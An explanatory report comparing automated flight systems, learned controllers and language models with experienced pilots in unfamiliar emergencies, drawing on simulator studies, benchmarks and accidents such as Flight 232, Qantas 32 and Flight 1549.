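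Gu and Jafarnejadsani simulated a Cessna 172 that had lost power. After the power loss, their system headed for a circle near the landing site, spiralled down to a set height, and lined up with the runway. It reached the site from five different starting points in calm air, and then in five kinds of windy weather, without any retuning of the autopilot.

Their tests were fairly easy, though. In calm air, the most demanding starting point required the aircraft to travel 3.2 metres forward for each metre of height it lost, and a Cessna 172 can manage about 9. The windy runs all began near that point. The winds were only 3 to 14 knots, with gusts adding 8 to 22, although Gu and Jafarnejadsani call the weather severe. Even a perfect score in five windy runs is compatible with a true success rate as low as 55 per cent.

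Their system also adapts less broadly than its name suggests. It stores a set of models, one for each expected fault, and the monitor picks the one that fits best. The controller then compensates for any remaining difference, within limits on bank and pitch. A person supplies the candidate landing sites. In a separate test with four sites, the planner ruled one out as unreachable and chose the site with the shortest landing time. It needed about three seconds to calculate each path, which is acceptable in a ten-minute glide but uses up valuable time in a three-minute one.

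### Steering an airliner with its engines

An adaptive controller can adjust how much it moves a control, but it cannot use a control that its designers left out. If an airliner loses hydraulic pressure, its ailerons, elevators and rudder may all stop responding, and then better estimates of their effect will not help. Engine thrust can still steer the aircraft. According to NASA, more thrust makes the aircraft climb, less makes it descend, and extra thrust on the left turns it right. Thrust changes slowly and the resulting forces are small, so a pilot would need extensive practice and intense concentration to fly this way by hand.

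NASA developed a computer system to control an aircraft with engine thrust after a series of hydraulic failures. The best known of these failures was on United Airlines Flight 232 in 1989, whose crew had improvised the method. According to the aviation journalist Graham Warwick, the pilot used the system through the ordinary autopilot controls. The vertical-speed knob changed the thrust of the engines together, and the heading knob changed the thrust on one side relative to the other.

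An F-15 fighter landed using only engine thrust for control in 1993. On 29 August 1995, test pilot Gordon Fullerton landed an MD-11 airliner the same way at Edwards Air Force Base, using NASA's propulsion-control system. NASA's *MD-11 Propulsion Controlled Aircraft* records that three months later, with better software, the MD-11 landed without the pilot needing to work the flight controls.

These were real landings of a full-size airliner, so they are strong evidence that a computer can fly an aircraft whose normal controls have failed. People discovered in an emergency that the throttles could replace those controls, and engineers then wrote a program that used the throttles more precisely than a person could. The landings are therefore not evidence that a computer can devise such a method itself. The program also has a limit, since thrust was available on both sides of the aircraft in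 every case the researchers studied, according to Tech Briefs.

Engineers could in principle let an adaptive controller operate every device that moves the aircraft, including the throttles, and measure what each one does. The controller might then learn to steer with the engines without being programmed to. Measuring would take time because engines respond slowly, and the controller would have to make small trial movements in an aircraft that is already hard to control.

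### Training on simulated failures

With reinforcement learning, most of the measuring happens before the flight. A controller flies a simulated aircraft many thousands of times, each time with a different random failure, wind or sensor error, and receives a reward for staying on course. Training strengthens the behaviour that earns more reward. Developers hope that a controller that has coped with enough variations will handle a real failure as it would another variation.

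To test whether a learned system works beyond its training data, researchers have to leave some failures out of training. Marquis and Farhood (2026), in *Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, did so with a simulated small uncrewed aircraft. In training, the rudder or one aileron stuck in a fixed position, up to half of its full movement in either direction. In the hardest test, the faulty surface jumped between positions every 0.2 to 1 second for up to ten seconds. They call this failure flutter, and it never occurred in training.

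Marquis and Farhood compared two ways of using information about the failure. An ordinary network received this information as extra input, along with speed, height and its other inputs. In the other designs, a small second network used the information to adjust the internal workings of the main one. FiLM and LoRA are two methods of doing this. The table gives the aircraft's greatest distance from the planned path when the rudder failed. The first two columns of figures are averages over many flights.

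| Controller | Rudder stuck | Rudder fluttering | Worst flight with flutter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 11.6 m | 79.4 m | 159.9 m |
| Adjusted network (FiLM) | 9.6 m | 18.7 m | 26.7 m |
| Adjusted network (LoRA) | 9.7 m | 20.1 m | 29.9 m |

All three controllers look about equally good when the rudder is stuck. When it flutters, the ordinary network's error grows nearly sevenfold, and the other two controllers' errors roughly double. A developer who had tested only stuck rudders would have had little reason to expect this. The fluttering rudder's positions were mostly within the range that the controllers had trained on, but its movement between them was new, so checking that every reading was within its training range would have missed most of the problem.

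Marquis and Farhood report how far flights strayed rather than the share that succeeded, but during training they ended any flight that strayed more than 25 metres. By that standard, the average flight with the ordinary network and a fluttering rudder would have failed badly. With a fluttering right aileron, the same network's average error rose only from 8.4 to 11.1 metres. A controller's performance under one new failure is therefore a poor guide to its performance under another.

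Small design choices mattered as well. The LoRA method has a setting that controls how much the second network can change. The controller handled flutter well with the setting at 32 or 64, but at 48 its maximum error averaged more than 150 metres. Marquis and Farhood attribute this to unstable training, so each version needs its own tests, even if a similar one has passed.

The controller in these simulations also had a great advantage over one in a real aircraft, because it constantly received data on which surface had failed and where it was. Sensors on the control surfaces could supply that data for a jammed rudder, but not for damage that no sensor was fitted to detect.

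Other studies report encouraging results on related problems. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) trained a controller against a second program that altered the aircraft's aerodynamics to make the task harder. The controller followed a path more closely, and with less control movement, than controllers trained on random changes. *Reinforcement Learning-based Fault-Tolerant Control for Quadrotor with Online Transformer Adaptation* (2025) tested a controller for four-rotor drones on an airframe not used in training, in 100 cases with partly failed rotors. It succeeded more often than the methods it was compared with, although a drone only had to stay within about 17 centimetres of its target for one second to count as a success.

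In all of these studies, the researchers chose what to vary. There is fairly good evidence that training can carry over to a new pattern of a familiar failure, but little evidence that it carries over to other kinds of failure. Marquis and Farhood included no failures of the elevator, which raises and lowers the nose. Testing their controllers on a jammed elevator, without further training, would show much more about how they handle unforeseen failures.

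### Language models and cockpit emergencies

A language model has learned from a vast range of text, including flight manuals, accident reports and physics books, so it may hold relevant knowledge about a failure that no flight simulation included. *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed test of whether models can use such knowledge in a cockpit. It uses a simulated instrument panel for two light aircraft, the single-engine Cessna 172S and the twin-engine Piper PA-44, and 73 emergency tasks based on the manufacturers' handbooks, including engine failures, fires, electrical faults and landing gear that would not extend.

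The model acted as the monitoring pilot. It could read instruments and set switches, while an imaginary captain flew the aircraft and chose where to land. Yuan and colleagues supplied no handbook or checklist, so the model had to recall the procedure. A run counted as a success only if the model achieved every goal and broke no safety rule.

Each of 12 models attempted each task three times. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did best, succeeding in 72.6 per cent of its runs, followed by Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash with 59.4 per cent. The weakest model succeeded in 12.3 per cent. Even GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in all three runs on only 53.4 per cent of tasks. Newer models are now available, so these scores may already understate what the best can do.

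Dangerous actions were fairly rare among the stronger models. GPT-5.6 Sol broke a safety rule in fewer than 3 per cent of its runs, and Gemini in 0.5 per cent. Across all the models, two thirds of the failed runs achieved the essential result, such as shutting down the correct engine, but missed some other step. The same model had often completed that step in another attempt at the same task. An airline would find this hard to accept, since crews use checklists largely to prevent such omissions.

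Yuan and colleagues also read 557 failed runs by four of the models. In 39 per cent of them, the model gave a reason for departing from the handbook. During an engine fire in the Piper, three of the four models closed a flap that lets air out of the engine compartment, reasoning that less air would starve the fire. The handbook requires the flap to be open. The models' reasoning is plausible and would suit some fires, but it is wrong for that aircraft. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not among the four, succeeded in all six engine-fire runs in the Cessna but in one of 12 in the Piper.

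The models did worst on electrical fires, which nine of the 12 never handled successfully. In one run, DeepSeek's V4 Pro left a standby battery connected, so the fire warning stayed on. The model checked the warning five times, suggested that it might stay lit until the crew reset something, opened the air vents, restored the power and ended the task. The information it needed was on the panel throughout, but the model explained it away. Pilots make this mistake too, and without a group of pilots doing the same tasks, there is no way to tell whether pilots or models make it more often.

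These tasks measure how well models remember and carry out known procedures, which is a separate skill from improvising. The scoring would even penalise some good improvisation. Under similar rules, Sullenberger's landing on the Hudson would have counted as a failure because he kept the flaps at setting 2 when his checklist called for 3.

*LeRAAT* (Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Stanford, describes an assistant that takes live data from a flight simulator, searches the aircraft's manuals and official guidance for relevant passages, and has a language model write advice from those passages instead of from memory. This should prevent many of the errors that come from confusing one aircraft with another. It will help less when no manual covers the emergency, as with the low-altitude engine failure on Flight 1549.

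The assistant was also tested in a Learjet, which 24 students at the US Air Force's test pilot school flew with and without it, according to FlightGlobal. The trial examined its effect on workload, decisions and the diagnosis of ambiguous failures, but the results were still pending when FlightGlobal reported on it. The team reserved rarer emergencies, such as one failure causing another, for the simulator because they were too dangerous to try in flight.

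This evidence includes few response times. Schlichting told Stanford University (2026) that the assistant returns guidance "within seconds". Yuan and colleagues recorded no times, but GPT-5.6 Sol took an average of 13.4 rounds of output to finish a task, which would be 67 seconds if each round took five seconds. They left the flying to the captain partly because earlier findings showed that language models are slower than conventional programs at predicting an aircraft's path. They add that the predictions in *PilotBench* (2026), a test based on real flight data, became worse when the aircraft manoeuvred sharply.

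### What unfamiliar puzzles can show

General models have become much better at tasks that nobody prepared them for. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games that come without instructions, so players must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. People can solve all of them. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best score by an AI model was 0.50 per cent when the test was released in March 2026. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. It scored 99.9 per cent with another harness, which manages the model's memory using features designed by OpenAI.

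This seriously weakens the argument that a learned system can only repeat its training, because the games are new to the model and it has to work out what is possible from what happens. The progress took six months, so claims about what such models cannot do may soon be out of date. The gap between the two harnesses shows that the surrounding software matters too, so aircraft makers would have to test the whole system, not just the model.

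But the games don't advance until the player acts, so a model can take a minute to choose a move and lose only computing time. An A320 gliding at 225 knots loses about 660 feet and travels almost two nautical miles in 30 seconds. In the reconstructions of Flight 1549, a delay that long put every runway out of reach.

A player can also explore a game with little risk, because a wrong move reveals something about the rules and the player can usually go on or start again. A pilot without engines cannot try a turn towards an airport and then undo it. The game also displays its state accurately, whereas a damaged aircraft may have false readings or none. Researchers could test the effect of these differences by putting a model in a flight simulator that does not pause, with failures that appear in no manual, and scoring both the choice and the time it took.

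Practical tasks with drones show similar progress. Anthropic reports that the company Andon tested 15 general models from three developers on five such tasks. By mid-2026, on four of the five, the models were close to Andon's baseline, and their strengths included detecting and following objects. On the fifth, reconstructing a scene, they had reached about 47 per cent of the baseline. None of the tasks involved an emergency, but an automated pilot would need to reconstruct a scene to judge an unfamiliar landing place.

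Slow reasoning could still be useful if most of it happened before anything failed. Hua and colleagues suggest mapping landing risks for a whole region in advance, because terrain, buildings and regulations change slowly. In an emergency, the drone would mainly look up the answer. They also propose having the model assess several options at once. A model aboard an airliner could also reason in advance by updating its choice of landing place throughout the climb, though a faster program would have to correct that choice for any damage.

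### Noticing that a case is unfamiliar

A system that recognised unfamiliar input could at least stop trusting its own answer. One common method measures how far the input lies from the training data, taking account of which measurements normally rise and fall together. Suppose throttle setting and engine speed have a correlation of 0.9 in normal flight. Write x and y for how far each is from its average, in standard deviations. Then the distance D is given by:

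D² = (x² − 2 × 0.9xy + y²) / (1 − 0.9²)

If the throttle and engine speed are both 1.5 above average, D is about 1.5, which is unremarkable. If the throttle is 1.5 above average and the engine speed is 1.5 below, D is 6.7. Each reading alone would pass a check of its normal range, but together they show that the engine is not responding normally to the throttle. An alarm set at 3 would go off at once.

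Another method trains several networks on the same data and compares their answers. Where they have data they tend to agree, and a wide disagreement suggests that they are guessing. It can fail quietly. Fit a second, simpler curve to the stalling speeds from earlier, using only the measurements at 0 and 30 degrees:

stalling speed = 150 × (1 + 0.0000829φ²)

At 60 degrees of bank, this curve gives 194.7 knots and the first gave 196.1. They differ by only 1.4 knots, but both are at least 16 knots too low. Networks with the same training data and general design can share errors, as separately written programs do.

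A third check compares what the aircraft does with what the system predicted. Adaptive controllers already do this, and the check needs no list of possible faults. However, it can detect a problem only after the aircraft has begun to deviate from the prediction, and a hazard such as rough ground at the landing site causes no deviation until touchdown.

Every monitor will also raise false alarms. One that checks once a second and is wrong in one check out of 10,000 will raise a false alarm about every three hours. Engineers can reduce these by requiring the signal to last for several seconds before the system acts, but that delays the response during the most valuable seconds of an emergency like Flight 1549.

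A correct alarm, like a warning that the aircraft has left its operating domain, does not determine what to do next. The system can hand over to a pilot, if there is one, who then has to work out the situation from scratch. In a Simplex design, it can switch to the simpler controller, which will keep the aircraft steady but not choose where it goes. The language model that checked the fire warning five times took the wrong action even though it had a working alarm.

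Designers can make the alarm more useful by having it trigger more cautious planning. When the monitor detects that the aircraft is behaving strangely, a planner could stop using its best estimate and choose a landing site that would still be within reach if the estimate were badly wrong. If the glide ratio could be either 17 to 1 or 12 to 1, the planner should prefer a site the aircraft can reach at 12 to 1. On Flight 1549, this rule would probably have eliminated the runways within seconds of the bird strike and left the river, provided the planner's map included the river as a landing site.

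## How experienced pilots perform in emergencies they have not practised

Like learned controllers, pilots train on some emergencies, may meet others, and cannot assume that what worked in the simulator will carry over. Most of the evidence on how they cope comes from simulator experiments with small groups of airline pilots. The evidence shows pilots coping less well than the landing on the Hudson would suggest, with large differences between individuals.

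### How experts decide quickly

The psychologist Gary Klein studied how fire commanders choose what to do at a burning building and found that experienced ones often didn't compare options. Gontar, Porstner and colleagues (2015), in *Pilots' Decision-Making under High Workload*, summarise the resulting theory, which Klein called recognition-primed decision making. The expert recognises the situation as a familiar type, which brings an action to mind. He imagines carrying it out, does it if it seems workable, and otherwise considers the next action that occurs to him.

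An expert takes the first option he thinks will work, so he decides sooner than if he compared every option, but he may miss a better one. Suppose a captain about to land sees a lorry drive onto the runway. He recognises a blocked runway, considers climbing away, imagines the climb and sees no problem with it, so he climbs. If there were a thunderstorm just beyond the runway, he would foresee the climb ending badly and consider adding a turn. An emergency planner instead scores every option on its list and picks the best.

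This method relies on memory, so experts are also largely extrapolating from limited data. In *Dynamic decision-making of airline pilots in low-fidelity simulation*, Rosa, Dahlstrom and colleagues (2021) describe a theory of decision-making, most of which a programmer could write as an algorithm. Each memory holds a situation, the decision taken and how well it worked. Someone in a new situation retrieves the most similar memories and repeats what worked, or turns to rules of thumb if nothing is similar enough.

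To use an analogy, a pilot has to choose which similarities matter. When comparing a river with a runway, he has to consider length and smoothness and ignore colour and texture. This is still extrapolation, because he assumes that what is true of one surface will be true of the other, and only some of it is. Wheels roll on tarmac but dig into water, so a pilot who took the analogy too far would lower the landing gear. If he knows enough about water, he may catch the mistake by imagining the landing.

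Pilots can also mistake one type of situation for another. In 2009 Klein and Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist best known for his work on errors of judgement, agreed that expert intuition deserves trust only in surroundings regular enough to learn from, and only after long practice with feedback. Ordinary flying meets both conditions fairly well, but a new kind of failure may meet neither. EASA warns that startled pilots can drop well-learned procedures in favour of "the first thing that comes to mind", which is close to how Klein describes experts succeeding.

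Gontar and colleagues tested how often airline pilots decide in this way. The airline assigned 120 pilots from its roster, in 60 crews, so the sample wasn't limited to volunteers. In a simulator, each crew was approaching Nice or New York when a hydraulic leak left the nose gear stuck partly down. The drag doubled fuel consumption, leaving about 30 minutes of flying. The leak also lengthened the landing distance, which the pilots had to calculate by hand before choosing a runway.

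Afterwards the crews reconstructed their thinking with record cards. The researchers classed a decision as recognition-primed only if neither pilot recalled comparing options. About 34 per cent of decisions met that test, compared with Klein's figure of 58 per cent for fire commanders. Longer service did not make recognition-primed decisions more likely. Instructors gave the crews that compared options better marks for planning and for reviewing their plans, but overall marks did not differ significantly.

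These pilots had trained for years in FOR-DEC, a decision-making method that includes listing options, and they had half an hour to use it. The experiment is decent evidence that crews analyse when time allows, but poor evidence about what they do in a three-minute emergency. It also relies on pilots' memories of their own thinking. Gontar and colleagues cite earlier research in which recognition-primed decisions gave better results than analysis under extreme time pressure.

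### Startle and surprise

A crew has to notice that something is wrong and understand what it is before choosing a response. Startle and surprise can both interfere with this. Startle is a physical reaction to something sudden, intense or threatening, such as a loud bang. Surprise is a mismatch between what a person expects and what they perceive, and it can arise slowly and quietly. According to *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017), a surprised pilot may have to replace their whole understanding of the situation before they can act properly, and stress makes that harder. A computer does not startle, but something similar to surprise occurs when the aircraft stops behaving as the computer's model predicts.

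In the best-known experiment on the subject, NASA psychologist Steve Casner and two airline pilots, Richard Geven and Kent Williams, tested 18 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator, using emergencies the pilots had practised many times (*How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?*, 2015). All 18 responded correctly when the emergencies came as they did in training, but the pilots often struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies came in different circumstances.

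The three emergencies were a stall, a sudden change of wind near the ground and an engine failure on takeoff, according to *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle, and surprise effects in the aviation context*. Pilots reacted more slowly to the surprising versions and carried out the procedures less well. Even the perfect score, 18 successes out of 18, is compatible with a true success rate as low as 85 per cent. The poorer performance under surprise matters more, because these pilots already knew the right response and needed only to recognise when to use it, so an emergency that requires a new response should be harder still.

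Landman and colleagues isolated the effect of surprise more carefully. They had 20 airline pilots practise recovering from stalls and then gave each pilot the same stall twice, once with warning and once by surprise. Before the surprise stall, the pilots believed that the experiment had moved on to a different subject, and the researchers had just asked them to look down at a rating scale beside the throttles. Half the pilots had the surprise stall first. The table shows how many pilots followed each part of the procedure.

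| Part of the recovery | Expected stall | Surprise stall |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off the automatic throttle first | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Began by pushing the nose down | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Kept the nose down enough to avoid a further stall warning | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Used the pitch trim to help | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

When surprised, the pilots got 20 of 80 steps right, compared with 46 when they were not. They took 4.1 seconds to respond instead of 2.0, partly because they were looking away, and lost about 1,690 feet of altitude instead of 1,510. All 20 pilots still recovered both times, and none exceeded a critical safety limit.

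The pilots forgot a drill they had practised within the hour, but every one of them saved the aircraft. For passengers, saving the aircraft matters more than remembering the drill, at least at a safe height. Either loss of height would have been fatal close to the ground. The experiment also shows why it is unwise to score people or machines by how closely they follow a procedure.

Varied training seems to help a great deal. In a follow-up experiment in the Netherlands, 20 airline pilots practised failures in a simulated light twin-propeller aircraft. Ten knew in advance what would fail and met the same failure several times in a row. For the other ten, the type of failure, its timing and the wind kept changing. All 20 then faced a combination of failures none of them had practised, in which one engine lost more than half its power during takeoff and the rudder later lost most of its effect.

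Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. A gap that large would occur by chance less than one time in 100. Four pilots in the second group lost control in the air, and three responded by adding power, which made it worse. The test followed the practice almost immediately, so it doesn't show how long the benefit lasts. Developers also use varied training for learned controllers, and it works for a similar reason, since varied examples make it easier to separate what matters from what happened to be constant.

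The size of the effect differs between people. *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* reports that pilots who startled more severely responded more slowly to sounds in a secondary task, even after allowing for general differences between individuals and between events. The researchers found no significant link when they compared whole scenarios, probably because differences in workload mattered more. Werfelman (2023), in *Managing the Unexpected*, describes a small study in which airline pilots took nearly twice as long as test pilots to react to unreliable airspeed readings. Developers who claim that a computer reacts faster than a pilot should therefore specify the kind of pilot.

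### The supermarket test

Rosa and colleagues studied a far larger group, 478 pilots from one major airline, using a task unrelated to aircraft. Each pilot imagined managing a supermarket whose cold store had broken down. He had eight minutes to bring the temperature to 4°C with a control marked from 0 to 200. The numbers didn't correspond to degrees, and the temperature responded only after a delay. Nobody told the pilots how the control worked, so they had to find out by using it.

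Four people independently examined the graph of each pilot's inputs and sorted the pilots by strategy. Pilots succeeded if they held the temperature within 0.4 degrees of the target towards the end of the test.

| Strategy | Pilots | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptor: waits to see the effect of a change, then adjusts | 143 | 116 (81%) |
| Cautious: keeps making small changes without waiting | 169 | 19 (11%) |
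| Changer: abandons one approach for another partway through | 52 | 7 (13%) |
| Oscillator: swings the control between extremes | 17 | 0 |
| No clear strategy | 97 | 44 (45%) |
| All pilots | 478 | 186 (39%) |

About 30 per cent of the pilots were adaptors, compared with about 20 per cent of the general population in earlier research. This suggests pilots are somewhat better than other people at controlling an unfamiliar system, though the figures come from separate studies. The oscillators had spent fewer years in aviation than the adaptors, but there were only 17 oscillators, and Rosa and colleagues acknowledge that some of them may not have taken the test seriously.

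In a press release, the University of Gävle applied these results to Flight 1549. It said that 30 per cent of active pilots could probably do what the captain did in New York, and that a further 35 per cent could most probably have done it too, but more slowly. The release therefore doesn't imply that 70 per cent of pilots would have failed on the Hudson. The experiment doesn't support either of the release's figures.

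The 30 per cent is the share of pilots who used one strategy, not the share who succeeded at the test. Of the 186 successful pilots, 44 had no clear strategy and another 26 were cautious or changed approach. The test also didn't measure whether pilots could choose a landing place. Sullenberger knew how his aircraft responded to its controls, but he had to decide where it could go, with a colleague's help and his life at stake. The test counted a cautious pilot as a failure if the cold store drifted half a degree from the target, but a similar imprecision might not have mattered on a river a mile wide.

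To justify the claim, the researchers would have to show that adaptors also do better in aircraft emergencies. They acknowledge in the paper that matching such simulations to real settings may not be straightforward. In the press release, however, Eduardo Rosa suggests that a poor result might be a reason for an airline to "refrain from using this particular pilot", which seems unjustified on this evidence. The test is useful mainly because it shows how widely professional pilots differ when they have no procedure to follow.

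### What experience and a second pilot are worth

Total flying hours are an imperfect measure of skill in emergencies. Most of a pilot's hours are uneventful, much like the flights that supply data to developers of automated systems. In the landing gear experiment, captains had on average more than twice as many hours as first officers but did not report benefiting more from their experience. Gontar and colleagues suggest that challenging events are too rare in normal flying, and simulator sessions too predictable, for pilots to gain experience that transfers to new situations.

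Other research finds that experience does help. Dolan (2024), in *Cognitive reflection linked to better decisions in aviation emergencies*, reports on 104 airline pilots with between 3,000 and 27,000 hours. In a simulator, they faced an engine failure and a loss of instruments at a high-altitude airport, and examiners graded their decisions. Pilots with more hours made better decisions, as did those who scored well on puzzles in which the obvious answer is wrong. Hours made the most difference among pilots who did poorly on the puzzles. The puzzle result fits badly with the idea that experts should simply trust their recognition of a situation, although the scenarios gave pilots time to reconsider. The pilots' reported stress made no clear difference, perhaps because they were not in real danger.

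Experience also seems to make pilots quicker to doubt a faulty instrument. The pilots in *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment* (2025) flew three simulated flights in which false satellite signals misled their navigation. Novices often kept trusting the satellite position even when other instruments clearly contradicted it, and some stuck to the original flight plan. Experts were more cautious, but when the clues were unclear, as they are likely to be in a new emergency, they too could use biased reasoning to keep their picture of events consistent.

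None of this evidence gives a success rate for emergencies in general. In an FAA-funded review, *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022) identify a gap in how researchers measure crews' ability to adapt during unexpected events on airline flights. They also argue that "if this, then that" checklists will become less adequate as aircraft grow more complex, because there will be too many possible states to write a procedure for each. Pilots' associations make the same argument against automation, but here it applies to pilots' own training.

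In simulator studies published in 2017, NASA researchers tested what a second pilot adds by giving airline pilots various system failures in a Boeing 737, with some pilots working in pairs and others alone. All the pilots coped with the failures, but those flying alone reported a much heavier workload and gave lower ratings for safety and performance. Since these were failures of known kinds, the studies suggest that one pilot can usually handle an emergency covered by a checklist, but with little spare capacity. They do not show whether a second pilot makes it more likely that someone thinks of an option outside the checklist.

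### United Airlines Flight 232

In real emergencies, crews have had to improvise, which they rarely have to do in simulators. Rosa and colleagues cite United Airlines Flight 232 as an emergency that no procedure could resolve. On 19 July 1989, the DC-10's tail engine burst on the way from Denver to Chicago. Fragments cut the pipes of all three hydraulic systems, and the pilots' controls stopped working. There was no checklist for this because the designers had considered the loss of all three systems practically impossible.

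The aircraft began rolling to the right. The captain, Al Haynes, closed the left throttle and opened the right one, and the right wing slowly came back up. Dennis Fitch, an instructor travelling as a passenger, then came forward and worked the two throttles while the others handled the radio, the planning and the controls that no longer responded. Every pilot learns that uneven thrust turns an aircraft, and the crew improvised by using this side effect as their main means of steering.

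About 45 minutes after the failure, the crew reached the airport at Sioux City, Iowa. Just before touchdown the right wing dropped and struck the ground, and the aircraft broke up. Of the 296 people aboard, 184 survived.

Of those on board, 184 survived the landing. The NTSB later had other DC-10 pilots try it in a simulator. They could control the speed, direction, rate of descent or point of touchdown separately, but hardly ever all at once. The board concluded that the damaged aircraft could not have landed safely on a runway, and that training crews for the attempt would not have helped.

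Haynes and his colleagues found the right idea within moments but could not carry it out as precisely as NASA's engines-only software later did. They also had no other method to choose, since only the throttles had any effect. Trying every control and noticing which one works takes less imagination than the crew is sometimes credited with.

### Qantas Flight 32

The crew of Qantas Flight 32 had plenty of procedures to follow but too little understanding of the aircraft's overall condition. One of the Airbus A380's four engines burst a few minutes after takeoff from Singapore on 4 November 2010, with 469 people aboard. Debris cut through wiring, fuel lines and hydraulic pipes, and the display began listing failures. According to Gontar and colleagues, the five pilots faced more than 100 procedures. The crew worked through many of them before deciding to stop and land.

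The captain, Richard de Crespigny, later wrote in his book *QF32* that each message reported another broken system, and he could no longer keep track of how they affected one another. So he asked instead what still worked. He imagined building a simple light aircraft from the remaining parts, with enough fuel, thrust, control and braking to reach the runway and stop on it.

The crew also chose not to follow some of the instructions on the display. One was to move fuel between tanks to correct an imbalance, but they suspected that the pipes were damaged. Before the approach, they tested how the aircraft handled at landing speed. With so many faults entered, their computer program couldn't at first find a workable landing distance. After they revised the entries, it calculated that they could land with about 100 metres of runway to spare. They stopped roughly 150 metres from the end of the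 runway, and nobody was hurt.

The crew devised their own description of the problem. A planner that converts failures into effects, such as the length of runway needed, works on a similar principle, so a machine could reason this way if it had an accurate list of what is damaged. The A380's computers did not have such a list for the fuel pipes, so the pilots relied on their own suspicions about the damage. They also had nearly two hours, which makes the flight weak evidence about emergencies as short as the one over New York.

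### Which emergencies people remember

A collection of famous rescues cannot show how often crews succeed. Four years before Flight 232, the pilots of Japan Air Lines Flight 123 also lost all their hydraulics and steered with engine thrust, but their Boeing 747 had lost most of its tail fin too. They kept it in the air for about half an hour before it hit a mountain, killing 520 of the 524 people aboard. In 2003 a missile hit a DHL cargo aircraft over Baghdad, and its crew of three used the same technique to land and survived. The three crews had much the same idea, and differences in damage probably affected the outcomes more than differences in ingenuity.

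Pilots' failures in ordinary emergencies are easier to forget than successes such as the landing on the Hudson. On 12 February 2009, four weeks after that landing, Colgan Air Flight 3407 crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing 50 people. *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity on pilot trainees performance and stress responses* cites the crash as an example of misjudgement after an unexpected stall. The crew pulled the nose up, overriding an automatic system designed to prevent that kind of accident. In June of the same year, Air France Flight 447 crashed after its pilots also mishandled a stall. These crashes are a reason not to assume that Sullenberger was typical of pilots in 2009.

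An opposite bias also affects the 80 per cent figure for human error. Lima Brugnara, de Andrade and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-II*, repeat the psychologist James Reason's observation that accidents stand out and normal flights do not. When a crew fixes a problem that had no procedure and lands as usual, the flight may leave no more than a line in a maintenance log.

The two biases can produce very different estimates. Suppose 100 crews meet an emergency for which they have no procedure. Seventy handle it without damage or news coverage, five save the flight but damage the aircraft and make the news, and 25 crash. The true success rate is 75 per cent. Someone who knows only the famous rescues will put it at 100 per cent. Accident files will include only the 30 flights that ended in damage or a crash, and five successes out of 30 is 17 per cent.

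The quiet cases are probably easier, so if pilots get credit for them, tests of an automated system should include them too. Otherwise the comparison would set pilots' results in all cases against a machine's results in only the worst ones, or the reverse.

### The best pilot, the median pilot or the crew

In arguments about Flight 1549, "experienced pilot" usually means the best pilots. The best crews show what is possible, and developers can learn from what they did, but they are too high a standard for replacing pilots because hardly any passengers fly with them. The supermarket test gives a rough sense of the gap between the best pilots and pilots as a whole, though it tells us little about flying. A machine that succeeded at it half the time would do worse than the adaptors, whose success rate was 81 per cent, but better than the pilots as a whole, whose rate was 39 per cent.

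Passengers care about the average chance of survival across all the crews who might be on duty. The median pilot can be a misleading standard, although it seems a more modest one. If 60 per cent of crews would survive an emergency, the median crew survives and pilots meet the standard, yet two flights in five still crash.

Automated systems should also be compared with a crew rather than an individual, since airliners fly with two pilots. If each pilot had a 39 per cent chance of solving a given problem, and their chances were independent, at least one of them would solve it 63 per cent of the time. Real crews would do worse when both pilots made the same mistake, or when the captain ignored a colleague who was right. The famous rescues are a poor guide to how a usual crew would perform, because they had more pilots. Flight 232 had four in the cockpit by the end and Qantas 32 had five, including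 instructors and examiners. The usual crew on a short flight is a captain and a first officer who may have met that morning.

A fair trial would therefore take pairs of pilots straight from the roster, as Gontar and colleagues did, and give them an emergency they had not practised and did not expect. It would count how many aircraft landed safely rather than how many checklist items the pilots completed. Such trials would be slow and expensive because pilots soon stop being surprised, but without them nobody can say how good an automated pilot has to be to match experienced pilots.

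## What automated systems have done in real emergencies

Real emergencies in which automated systems took control of the aircraft are a partial substitute for such trials. The systems have done well when the pilot could not fly but the aircraft was sound, and badly when the software received false readings. None of these systems was designed to improvise, so it matters how new each emergency was to the system.

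### Garmin's Autoland

Autoland is meant to land an aircraft whose pilot has collapsed. AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft* (2026) reports that the system was first approved in May 2020, on the single-engine Piper M600, and that more than 2,500 aircraft of over 15 models now carry it. Twin-engine jets joined them this year.

Anyone aboard can start the system by pressing a button. It can also start by itself after a loss of cabin pressure, after the autopilot has had to level out unstable flight, or when the pilot has touched nothing for a long time. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024) says the system then waits up to ten seconds after a button press, or two minutes after an automatic trigger, so that a conscious pilot can cancel. The pilot can take control later by disconnecting the autopilot.

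If the cabin loses pressure, a separate emergency descent mode acts first. By default it turns the aircraft 90 degrees to the left and descends to 15,000 feet, where a pilot short of oxygen has a better chance of recovering. If nobody has switched that mode off by then, Autoland takes over.

To choose an airport, the program searches its database for airports within 200 nautical miles, or within the range of the remaining fuel if that is less. It considers only those with a published satellite-guided approach and a large enough runway, which for one small Cirrus means at least 4,500 feet long and 75 feet wide, according to AOPA. Twin & Turbine (2023) reports that it then adds up weighted scores for factors such as weather, fuel and whether the airport has a control tower. The method is much like Atkins's runway score. In Plane & Pilot's *Teaching Garmin Autoland To Think Like A Pilot*, Garmin's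 engineers say the process takes three-tenths of a second.

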